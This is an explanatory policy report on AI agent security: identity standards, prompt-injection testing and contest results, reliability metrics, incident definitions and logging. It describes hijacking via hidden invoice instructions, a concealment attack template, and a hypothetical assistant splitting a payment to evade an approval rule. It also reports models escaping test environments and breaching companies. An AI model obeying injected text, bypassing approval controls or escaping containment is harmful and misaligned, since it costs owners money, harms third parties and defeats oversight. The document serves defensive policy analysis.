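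Signed messages between agents have a similar limit. Google's Agent2Agent protocol uses signatures to protect integrity, but Otsuka and colleagues found that the protocol leaves decisions about identity and authorization to other protocols. The bank may know for certain which agent sent an order but not whether the agent was authorized to send it.

Provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from, would help with that decision. CaMeL's source labels are one form of it, and an identity system could pass such labels from one agent to the next. But the labels have to stay attached to the data as the model processes it. When an assistant summarizes ten emails in one paragraph, it is hard to tell which email a given sentence came from.

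### NIST's own work on agent identity

While the request was still open, another part of NIST began a separate consultation. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. On February 5, it released a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposed to demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents. The proposal gives three of them distinct roles:

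- OAuth governs the tokens that set out what an agent may do.
- SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs, so that an agent can prove which program it is. The OpenID Foundation liked it because it needs no fixed, stored secret.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets agents find and use outside tools and data. It relies on OAuth for authorization.

In the payment example, SPIFFE could supply the agents' keys, OAuth the tokens, and MCP the connection to the mailbox. But the OpenID Foundation complained that MCP connections did not pass along who the user was, which agent was acting or what it was allowed to do. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a July draft from the internet standards body, describes how to combine SPIFFE and OAuth so that the user's identity remains available for authorization decisions and audit records.

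Booth and colleagues limited the first project to agents inside organizations and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. This is a sensible start because a company can control its own agents, but it postpones the Better Identity Coalition's shopping problem and much of what the trust fabric is for. Booth and colleagues also asked how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to limit the damage after a successful prompt injection.

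NIST followed with two blog posts. In *Back to the Future*, published on August 27, Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warned against shared credentials, long-lived tokens, broad access and too many approval requests. They also warned about agents that run on a user's computer under the user's account, because the agent's commands then look like the user's. For companies, they considered OAuth and SPIFFE a good starting point. They saw consumers as a harder case, because a shop or bank has little control over a customer's agent. They expected people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

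On October 27, Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy published the second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Its title uses a term that the IETF draft had defined in July. Earlier, on September 15, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

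There is little evidence that the responses to CAISI's request shaped this work. Booth and colleagues mentioned the request but called their own questions distinct from it. They cited no responses and published more than a month before the comment period closed. Fisher and Galluzzo credited comments on the concept paper and conversations with people in the field, but didn't mention the request. NIST introduced the October post only as the second in the same series, also without mentioning the request.

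The August post resembles the OpenID Foundation's filing, and its call to treat agents as "first-class entities" is close to Okta's phrase, but both the advice and the phrase are common among identity specialists. NIST's identity staff also had many other comments to draw on. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a November talk on how responses to the concept paper had shaped the planned project, reports more than 600 formal responses.

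The government also needs the results for its own agents. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### What a valid credential can't show

Suppose every part of the payment chain works, but Hill Paper is dishonest. Its invoice is for $1,200 but contains a hidden instruction to pay $1,900. The assistant follows the instruction and requests a token in its own name. The payment is to a listed supplier and below the owner's $2,000 limit, so the token service issues the token. The bank confirms the signature, the key and the owner's authority. The company loses $700 even though all the identity checks were correct.

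Otsuka and colleagues point out that SPIFFE can prove that a trusted process is running but not what the process will do next. The OpenID Foundation likewise acknowledged that its trust framework does not address prompt injection. Identity still helps after a hijacking. SpruceID, a digital credentials company, argued in connection with the concept paper that limits on an agent's powers contain the damage and that cryptographic attribution traces each action to a responsible party. In the example, the limit keeps the loss to hundreds of dollars, and the log shows which agent asked for the money. The company can't tell why the agent asked unless it also kept the invoice and a record that the assistant had read it.

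A hijacked agent may also try to get around its limits. Fisher and Galluzzo warned that agents can find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. They also described an MCP feature that lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. MCP's documentation warns against using this feature to request sensitive information, but a hijacked agent could still ask its owner to type in a bank password "to finish the payment". An owner who complied would again be sharing a login, but with an agent that someone else controls.

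## How can an agent's security be measured?

Before buying an invoice assistant, the owner of the small business can ask whether it has its own login and whether software limits its payments. The owner will find it harder to learn how often the assistant would obey a stranger's email. No agreed test measures this for a particular agent, and several respondents wanted better tests. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. The Frontier Model Forum wanted attack tests that use highly realistic production environments.

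Banks still had a similar problem in September. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues wrote in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) that the industry had no shared way to describe, check or compare how reliably agents stay within their limits. Federal banking agencies had also left agents out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk.

### How a hijacking test works

Researchers do have a standard way to test whether an agent obeys planted instructions. For the invoice assistant, it would go like this:

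1. The tester sets up a simulated mailbox and bank and gives the assistant a normal task, such as paying the bills that are due.
2. The tester hides an instruction in one of the emails, such as an order to send $500 to another account.
3. The assistant does its work.
4. A program checks the simulated bank's records. If the $500 has gone to the other account, the attack succeeded.

The attack success rate is the share of runs in which step 4 finds that payment. The assistant's own account doesn't count. If it reports that it ignored a suspicious email but the money has gone, the run is still a successful attack.

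AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Narisetty's team used to test Progent, comes from ETH Zurich in Switzerland and works in much this way. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment with it from January 2025, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The staff tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had done well against AgentDojo's existing attacks. With the UK AI Security Institute, they wrote new attacks using some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the strongest old one.

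Setting tasks aside showed that the attackers hadn't just tuned their wording to the test questions. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking simulations, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the victim's system. The model is long out of date, and the 81 percent doesn't tell us how vulnerable agents on sale now are. But the gap between the two figures still suggests that any test using a fixed list of attacks can understate an agent's vulnerability. Nasr and colleagues later found the same problem in tests of defenses.

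CAISI also looked at what the attacker gained, using five goals that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent, but success varied widely by goal. The file theft rarely worked, while getting the agent to download and run a malicious script, which can enable many other attacks, often did. Each goal counted for a fifth of the average, so a developer could have lowered it by up to 20 percentage points by blocking only the harmless email.

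### The Gray Swan competition

CAISI's next large set of results came from a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Dziemian (2026) announced the results in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* on March 18, nine days after comments on the request closed, so respondents could not use them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the contest. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. After removing exact duplicates, the organizers had 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Participants hijacked every model at least once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, larger Gray Swan contest with 22 models and 1.8 million attacks,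 more than 60,000 of which succeeded.

In the newer contest, an attack usually had to do harm and hide it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message tells the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. A program checked what the agent had done, and in most scenarios a language model also graded whether the agent's final message revealed the attack.

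The results for the most and least robust models show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success rate in a later test of attacks that had already beaten some model | 2.5% | 45% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was 17 times as hard to hijack by the first measure, but less than three times as good by the second. The first measure is useful for estimating how much effort an attack takes. Someone protecting a company's bank account should probably care more about the second, which is useful for judging whether a determined attacker will eventually get a particular thing.

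The headline rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see how the agent responded to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted 67,634 attacks. Dividing the successes by submissions instead of all attempts would raise the overall success rate from 3.2 percent to 12.8 percent. The rates are also lower because an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final message concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16 percent of the time, but only about half of those hijackings met the concealment requirement. Hijackings that aren't concealed can still do harm, since an owner who notices an unauthorized payment may not get the money back.

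In other ways, the contest made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants saw the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound. But the bound applies only to attacks of this kind, because participants couldn't follow up over several turns.

Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies whose models were in the contest helped pay for it and design the scenarios. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did well. The organizers hid the models' names from participants, which prevents one kind of bias, but the scenarios could still resemble the material on which a developer trained its model. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, and they suggested that something like this may explain why attacks on coding agents succeeded less often than attacks on other agents.

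CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that how often attackers succeeded differed sharply between models and didn't vary consistently with capability, so buyers can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to hijack.

All 13 models are now old. OpenAI reported on October 7 that a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections and 97.13 percent of indirect ones, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). Those rates look much better than Gemini 4 Argon's result in Kurakin and colleagues' test, in which the attacker had hundreds of tries. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider during long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor works in AI security, so it benefits when such attacks look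 serious.

The attackers had different goals, skills and numbers of tries, so these results don't contradict one another, but they also can't be put on one scale. The best new models are probably much harder to hijack than those of 2025, but the business owner still can't look up how two invoice assistants compare.

### Why repeated attempts matter

Suppose each hostile email has a 1 percent chance of hijacking the assistant, regardless of what happened with earlier emails. Each email then has a 99 percent chance of failing, and the chance that a hundred all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. So the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. In general, if each attempt has a success rate of *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

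| Emails sent | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and they often aren't. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 percent after one try to 80 percent after 25. If every try had had an independent 57 percent chance of success, the chance of 25 straight failures would have been less than one in a billion, and the average would have reached almost 100 percent. It probably stayed lower because some attacks were much harder than others. In the extreme case, if four attacks always succeed and the fifth never does, the average stays at 80 percent however many times they are repeated.

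Anthropic's figures for repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 also rose more slowly than the formula predicts. Applying the formula to an average rate can therefore overstate the danger of repeated attacks.

It can also make them look less dangerous, because attackers learn. During the Gray Swan contest, successes against several models began to climb faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing a method that had worked. One template told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes in wording, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

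The same thing matters to a company that supplies many customers. Say 10,000 businesses use the same assistant, and a stranger sends all of them one email that has a 1 percent chance of working. If the outcomes were independent, about 100 businesses would lose money. If all the assistants share the same weakness, the email may work on nearly all of them or on none. The average loss is the same in both cases, but in the second an insurer would have to prepare for a much larger loss at one time. Buying from different developers offers limited protection, since attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model.

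Shared templates also mean that the 8,648 successful attacks exploit far fewer than 8,648 separate weaknesses. The organizers removed identical attacks but kept those that differed by a word. Someone who wants to fix an agent needs to know how many separate weaknesses it has. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported in November on research in which training agents on more injections made them easier to hijack. Zorz warned that a bigger collection may contain the same attack many times.

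### Reliability when nobody attacks

The researchers from Princeton University scored their 14 models on twelve metrics, which they put into four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with a failed tool, a changed data format or a request in different words.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.
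- Safety is how often it breaks set rules, such as a ban on unauthorized changes, and how much harm results.

To calculate one consistency metric, the researchers run a task several times, take the share of successes *p*, and compute (2*p* − 1)². Suppose the airline agent in their example should approve a refund and does so in three of five attempts. Then *p* is 0.6 and the score is 0.04 out of 1. An agent that wrongly refuses all five times scores a perfect 1. This is useful to know because if an agent always fails at the same task, its owner can stop giving it that task.

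*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the comment, has since appeared in a revised version. It covers 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, and the main finding still holds. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on a set of airline customer-service tasks and barely at all on a broader set that involved web browsing and handling files. Recent models broke rules less often, but the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for anyone who wants an agent to pay invoices.

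A single safety score can hide the difference between rare serious violations and more frequent minor ones. Rabanser and colleagues calculate theirs by multiplying the frequency of violations by their average severity and subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 1 percent of tasks, always seriously, therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that breaks one in 4 percent of tasks, always in a minor way. Most owners would much prefer the second agent. Rabanser and colleagues also report frequency and severity separately, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. It recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, since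 an agent can take a harmful step and still reach the right result.

The Princeton University researchers' target for critical infrastructure, 99.9 to 99.999 percent, is their own judgment, not an existing standard for agents. By contrast, they thought an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time might be a useful assistant but was unacceptable without supervision.

| Success rate | Failures per 10,000 tasks | Average time between failures at 100 tasks a day |
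|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | About 2.4 hours |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10 days |
| 99.999% | 0.1 | 1,000 days |

Their range is wide, with the top allowing a hundredth as many failures as the bottom. The word "task" is also vague, since it could mean reading a gauge or shutting down a turbine. The researchers wanted NIST to match reliability requirements to particular uses, as safety standards for industrial equipment do, which would resolve some of this ambiguity. They also warned against predicting when agents will be good enough by extending the current trend in a straight line, because the last few percentage points of failure are the hardest to remove.

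It would also be hard to prove that an agent had reached either target. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. For once in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000. The Princeton study ran its larger set of 165 tasks five times per model under normal conditions, and those 825 runs were too few to establish 99.9 percent reliability even with a perfect score. The test tasks must also have a lower error rate than the agent. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original benchmark's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

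Repeating a test won't make the score more representative if agents behave differently when they know they are being tested. An assistant that is less careful in a real bank than in a simulated one would get a misleadingly good score on every run. Mallah wanted evaluations to allow for this possibility.

### Why a reliable agent may still be insecure

Rabanser and colleagues explicitly excluded attacks from their study, and a buyer shouldn't read a reliability score as a security score. Reliability is a share of ordinary tasks, while the attack success rate is a share of attacks. If GPT-6 Sol's 97.13 percent means that 2.87 percent of indirect injections succeeded, that is 287 hijackings per 10,000 attacks. To convert this into failures per 10,000 invoices, the owner would have to know how many invoices are hostile. If one in 1,000 is, the agent would fail on about 0.3 per 10,000. But an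 attacker can raise that rate at any time by sending more hostile invoices.

An agent's security depends on whether it consistently resists attacks. Consistent behavior in general is useful in ordinary work, but it can even help an attacker who tests an email privately on the same assistant and wants it to respond the same way next time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

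An assistant that resists every attack from outsiders may still pay the wrong amount, so a buyer needs test results for both security and accuracy on the same version of the product.

### What should developers disclose?

NIST asked in question 3(c) what model developers should tell the companies that build agents on their models. Only ten of the 39 detailed entries in Wallsten and Oh Lam's roundup cover this question. Those ten include the entries for Hugging Face, Databricks, Lockheed Martin and Splunk, but not those for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have much of the relevant information. The question wasn't on CAISI's priority list, and either company may have discussed the subject under another heading.

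The experiments suggest that a single attack success rate is of little use to a builder who doesn't also know the number of tries, whether the attacker could adapt, which protections were on, and what the attacker was trying to do. A builder who knows only OpenAI's two percentages for GPT-6 Sol can't work out how likely a persistent stranger is to get a payment through. Builders also need to be told when the model changes. The Princeton University researchers recommended repeating tests at regular intervals because each update can alter an agent's reliability even if its accuracy looks the same.

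Public documentation often falls well short of this. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which the MIT team attached to its comment, documented 30 agents and found that most of their developers shared little about safety and evaluations. Without that information, a buyer can't tell whether a developer tested an agent but didn't publish the results or never tested it at all.

An agent's security depends partly on what it can reach, which the builder and the customer decide, so documents from the model's developer aren't enough to assess it. An assistant with read-only access to a test mailbox is a much smaller risk than the same assistant with access to the company's bank account. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a profile for each deployed agent. The profile would list the model version, tools, credentials and settings, and include a claim that the agent stays within stated limits under those conditions.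 A tester could disprove the claim, for example by finding that a documented control is missing from the running system. A new model or tool could void the profile. At the lowest of three levels, the institution assembles its own evidence, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the tests.

This would answer much of the owner's question about limits, but not the one about hostile emails, because the draft doesn't cover whether cybersecurity is adequate. It would also be a lot of work for a small business. It might be more realistic for the assistant's builder to prepare the profile and leave the owner a few settings to confirm.

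NIST also asked which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities. The clearest example is the text of a working attack. The attacks defenders would learn most from are also the most dangerous to publish. In the contest, attacks that beat the most robust model worked widely on the others. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

Gray Swan dealt with this by sharing different amounts with different groups. It published the test software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. Each developer in the partnership received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and CAISI and its British counterpart received everything. This seems a sensible compromise, although people who run Qwen themselves bear some of the risk, and developers outside the partnership learn less.

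Publishing full transcripts raises the same difficulty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to separate NIST guidance on benchmarks, calls for evaluators to release them because only a record of the whole task reveals rule-breaking along the way. The Princeton researchers had found the wrong charges and refunds by reading such records. Publishing the transcript of an ordinary reliability test does little harm once personal data is removed. But the transcript of a successful hijacking contains the attack, so a developer would have to cut the most informative part or share it privately.

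Gray Swan also offers to run its full benchmark on request, so a company can learn how well its agent resists attacks without seeing the ones that succeeded. The company could compare the score with other agents' scores on the same attacks. But the score would go out of date as attackers found new attacks, so somebody would have to keep paying people to look for them.

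## When does harm by an authorized agent count as a security incident?

Even if an assistant scores well on tests, the owner of the small business still has to decide what to do when money goes missing. A company that treats the loss as a security incident normally starts a response plan, preserves the evidence and notifies others, while one that treats it as a bookkeeping error corrects the books and keeps using the assistant. NIST takes its definition of an incident from a 2014 law, and Anthropic and Microsoft told CAISI that the definition fits agents badly.

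### The federal definition

The law is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA). Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) quote its definition in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the current version of SP 800-61. An occurrence is an incident if it meets either of two tests:

- It jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system "without lawful authority", or is about to.
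- It violates a law, security policy, security procedure or acceptable use policy, or is about to.

Nelson and colleagues distinguish incidents from adverse events, which include any event with a negative consequence, such as a power failure. A payment to the wrong account is therefore an adverse event but may not be an incident. All seven of their examples of incidents involve an attacker, such as one who takes over email accounts by phishing and uses them for financial fraud.

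Anthropic said that an agent acting against its operator's wishes arguably still has lawful authority, because the operator granted the access it used. In one example, a company bars an agent from the HR system, but the agent works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The agent has permission to read every file it uses, so there is technically no breach of confidentiality.

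Anthropic found the same gap in other NIST publications. The draft guidelines on misuse cover only deliberate misuse, and the taxonomy of attacks leaves out failures caused by design flaws. An early draft of the generative AI supplement listed misaligned goals as a risk, but NIST dropped that wording from the final version. Anthropic considered each document's scope reasonable on its own. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Microsoft also said that FISMA and SP 800-61 don't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm.

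Anthropic based its argument on the first test. The second test doesn't mention lawful authority or require damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the company had a security policy against agents inferring personnel data, the salary case would be an incident regardless of which files the agent could open. The gap is therefore narrower than Anthropic suggested, but it still exists because a policy written for employees may not cover what an agent can deduce or how it can pass on a message.

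Authority also depends on whose system is involved. The business owner can let the assistant use the company's mailbox but can't authorize it to enter a supplier's server. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached the systems of three companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*. Just over a week earlier, OpenAI said that two of its agents had entered Hugging Face's servers without permission. These cases easily fit the federal definition because the systems' owners had not authorized the access. Anthropic's objection applies to harm within the systems an agent is allowed to use.

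### Three payments

Suppose the owner requires approval for any payment above $2,000, and three things go wrong.

A stranger hijacks the assistant with an email, and the assistant sends the stranger $1,500. The assistant's login was valid, but the stranger had no authority over the company's money, so the payment meets the first test. This case closely resembles the phishing example, with the assistant in place of the stolen email account.

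The next day, the assistant misreads an invoice and pays a supplier $1,700 instead of $1,100. The company's accounts are now wrong, which is a loss of integrity. But the owner authorized the assistant to pay that supplier, and misreading a digit doesn't violate a security policy. This is probably an adverse event, not an incident.

Then a $3,000 invoice arrives while the owner is away. Nobody has told the assistant to avoid the approval rule, but it pays the invoice in two installments of $1,500. The supplier gets the right amount and the books are accurate, but the assistant has bypassed a control. Under the federal definition, this is an incident only if the approval rule counts as a security policy or procedure, and the owner may have thought of it only as a spending rule.

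Dropping the words "without lawful authority" wouldn't solve the problem. CISA used a definition without them in a 2024 exercise with more than 50 AI experts, SecurityWeek reported, but it counted an event as an incident only if it disrupted the AI system's behavior enough that someone had to intervene. One misread digit would hardly qualify, and neither would the split payment, since the assistant kept working normally.

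### The October 2026 key practices

In October 2026, CAISI, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) defined a new kind of incident alongside the existing one in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had said that their models escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

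The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They added that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The ten practices are voluntary and fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organization ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors |
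| Respond | Collect and analyze evidence; limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

Most of the technical advice applies established security principles, such as restricting what an agent can reach and being able to stop it quickly. The agencies also told developers to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Johnson reported that the agencies wanted company leaders to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

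The agencies' definition of an agent closely follows the one in CAISI's request, with "SI" in place of "AI", but adds that an agent acts autonomously toward a specified goal. The agencies also wrote that agent systems "typically" combine a model with scaffolding, so a system built differently could still qualify. The request covered only agents that can cause lasting changes outside themselves, but the new definition doesn't have that limit. The broader definition suits a test laboratory, where an agent might switch off its own monitoring without affecting anything outside.

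An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies, controls or security measures meant to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. In a footnote, the agencies explained that actions resulting from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, because an adversary directed them, and so are not treated as the primary cause of a control incident.

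The two definitions give different results for the three payments:

| Payment | Federal definition | October 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 to a stranger after a hijacking | Incident | Not a control incident, because the stranger instructed it |
| $1,700 instead of $1,100 after a misreading | Probably not an incident | Probably not, because no control was compromised |
| $3,000 split to avoid the approval rule | Incident only if the rule is a security policy or procedure | Control incident, if significant |

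The new definition therefore covers the kind of case that Anthropic and Microsoft said the old one missed. The misread invoice probably doesn't meet either definition, although it damages the integrity of the accounts and so counts as a security risk under CAISI's request. Excluding it seems acceptable when the result is a $600 overpayment, but less so if the same kind of mistake corrupts a hospital's medication records.

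The word "implicit" helps with the salary example because a company that bars an agent from the HR system presumably doesn't want it to reconstruct the same data from other files. But implicit policies are unwritten, so two companies could classify the same behavior differently. The agencies advised organizations to set incident criteria and severity scores in advance, and listed severity scoring as an area for future work.

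A mixed case is harder to classify. Suppose a stranger emails the assistant a demand for $3,000, and the assistant decides on its own to split the payment to evade the approval rule. The stranger directed the payment but not the split. The main definition excludes only actions that someone directed, so the split could count as a control incident. But the footnote excludes actions "resulting from" an injection, which suggests the split doesn't count. A company would be wise to investigate both the hijacking and the evasion.

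NIST divided its own plans along similar lines. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, proposed one project on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety. In November, NIST listed updating SP 800-61 among the main areas for future work, according to its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). An update could add examples of incidents without an attacker and explain how the policy test applies to agents. But the definition is in a statute, so only Congress can change it.

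### What to record

To tell which of the three payments was a hijacking, an investigator needs to know what the owner asked for, what the assistant read and what it did next. Anthropic recommended recording this in the scaffold, because every action passes through it.

The best list of what to record comes from outside the docket. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. The paper recommends tracing the whole sequence of steps that led to the harm, including messages, tool use, execution logs, and every time the agent read or changed its memory. It also recommends recording how much autonomy the agent had and which agent delegated work to which.

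The memory record matters most in the delayed attack, where the assistant saves a false account number in March and pays the stranger in April. A log of April's activity would show an ordinary payment to an account in the assistant's notes. The investigator would need the record of when the note changed to trace the payment back to the March email.

Old logs may no longer exist when someone needs them. The European Union's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, though this requirement has been postponed to December 2027 or later. Pustozerova and colleagues warned that this period could end before anyone notices an attack built up gradually. They also noted that the act doesn't specify log fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation.

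Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Partnership on AI, Splunk and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology all called logging and observability standards underdeveloped. Splunk sells monitoring products and would benefit from more demand for them, but CAISI had heard much the same from others. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) drew on three workshops from 2025 and 87 papers. It found that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology were still at an early stage, with gaps in logging across distributed infrastructure, detecting deceptive behavior and sharing information about incidents. This evidence is mostly independent of the docket, although one of the report's outside reviewers came from Partnership on AI.

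Rao and colleagues sorted monitoring into six categories, which help explain how a company could miss some of the bad payments. Security monitoring is meant to detect attacks and misuse, so it should cover the hijacking. The misread invoice falls under functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended. The split payment could fall under functionality or compliance. If different teams handle these categories and keep separate logs, they may all miss that the same assistant made all three payments.

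People or AI systems also have to read the logs. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organization METR, told Congress in October that leading developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in test environments. Johnson said there was too much data for people to go through. Anthropic had told NIST in March that its tests of whether monitors catch harmful actions showed "meaningful but incomplete coverage". In the October document, the agencies advised organizations to check and protect their monitors as well as the agents.

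More detailed logs create more privacy risk because they may hold suppliers' bank details, employees' salaries and private emails. Pustozerova and colleagues warned that incident reports could leak such data and that attackers could target the reporting system. They also noted that reports must comply with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. One compromise would be to keep a basic record of actions for years but delete the full text of emails after a few months. The investigator could still find the March email that changed the account number, but might not be able to read the instruction in it.

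### What happens to the victims?

Parnes (2026) criticized the key practices for neglecting outsiders whom an agent harms. The December 3 opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argued that the document leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

The charge is only partly fair. One of the agencies' ten practices is coordinating with affected parties. The agencies also recommended that developers set up a channel for affected third parties to report incidents and send information. Reporting is the last stage listed, but the agencies wanted organizations to use the practices throughout an incident, so the order doesn't mean that victims should be told last.

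The criticism is stronger when it concerns what victims can demand. Victims can't force a developer to follow a voluntary practice, and the agencies wrote mainly for the companies whose agents cause the harm. A victim may also learn about a breach only from the developer. Anthropic found the breaches at the three companies by reviewing its own models after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Johnson, many researchers at the leading companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred over the summer. If they were right, some victims may still not know. Representative Greg Casar pressed Anthropic in a follow-up letter about its rules for reporting incidents to affected parties and the government.

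If a stranger uses prompt injection to hijack one company's agent and damage another company's systems, that isn't primarily a control incident, because prompt injection is excluded. The new reporting practices therefore may not clearly apply. The second company would have to rely on ordinary incident response, even though the damage could be the same as if the agent had acted unprompted.

### Sharing vulnerabilities and incidents

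Several respondents wanted companies to learn from one another's failures. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a shared database of AI vulnerabilities, similar to the public CVE catalog of software flaws, and an extension of MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of methods for attacking AI. The Agentic Futures Initiative wanted to use information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which companies in an industry warn each other about threats.

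CVE already lists flaws in agent products other than OpenClaw, and Pustozerova and colleagues cited entries for GitHub Copilot and Copilot Studio. But a prompt injection may also work on other developers' models, whereas a typical software flaw affects particular versions of a product and goes away when users install a fix. Pustozerova and colleagues considered it an open question how to determine whether one agent's vulnerability also affects others. A useful database would therefore have to describe the method of attack and list the agents it had worked on, without giving attackers a ready-made prompt.

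Companies may also worry that sharing information with competitors will break antitrust law. A 2014 federal policy statement partly addresses this worry for cyber threat information, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute pointed out that the statement defines such information mainly by technical indicators, such as malicious web addresses. The institute wanted the definition to include patterns of indirect prompt injection and signs of poisoned training data.

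Sharing information about AI incidents has some precedent. CISA tested a draft playbook for it with AI companies and critical infrastructure organizations, as described in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The Foundation for American Innovation proposed building incident reporting into the technical layer that oversees agents while they run. This could make reports faster and more complete, but a company would still have to decide which reports to share outside the company.

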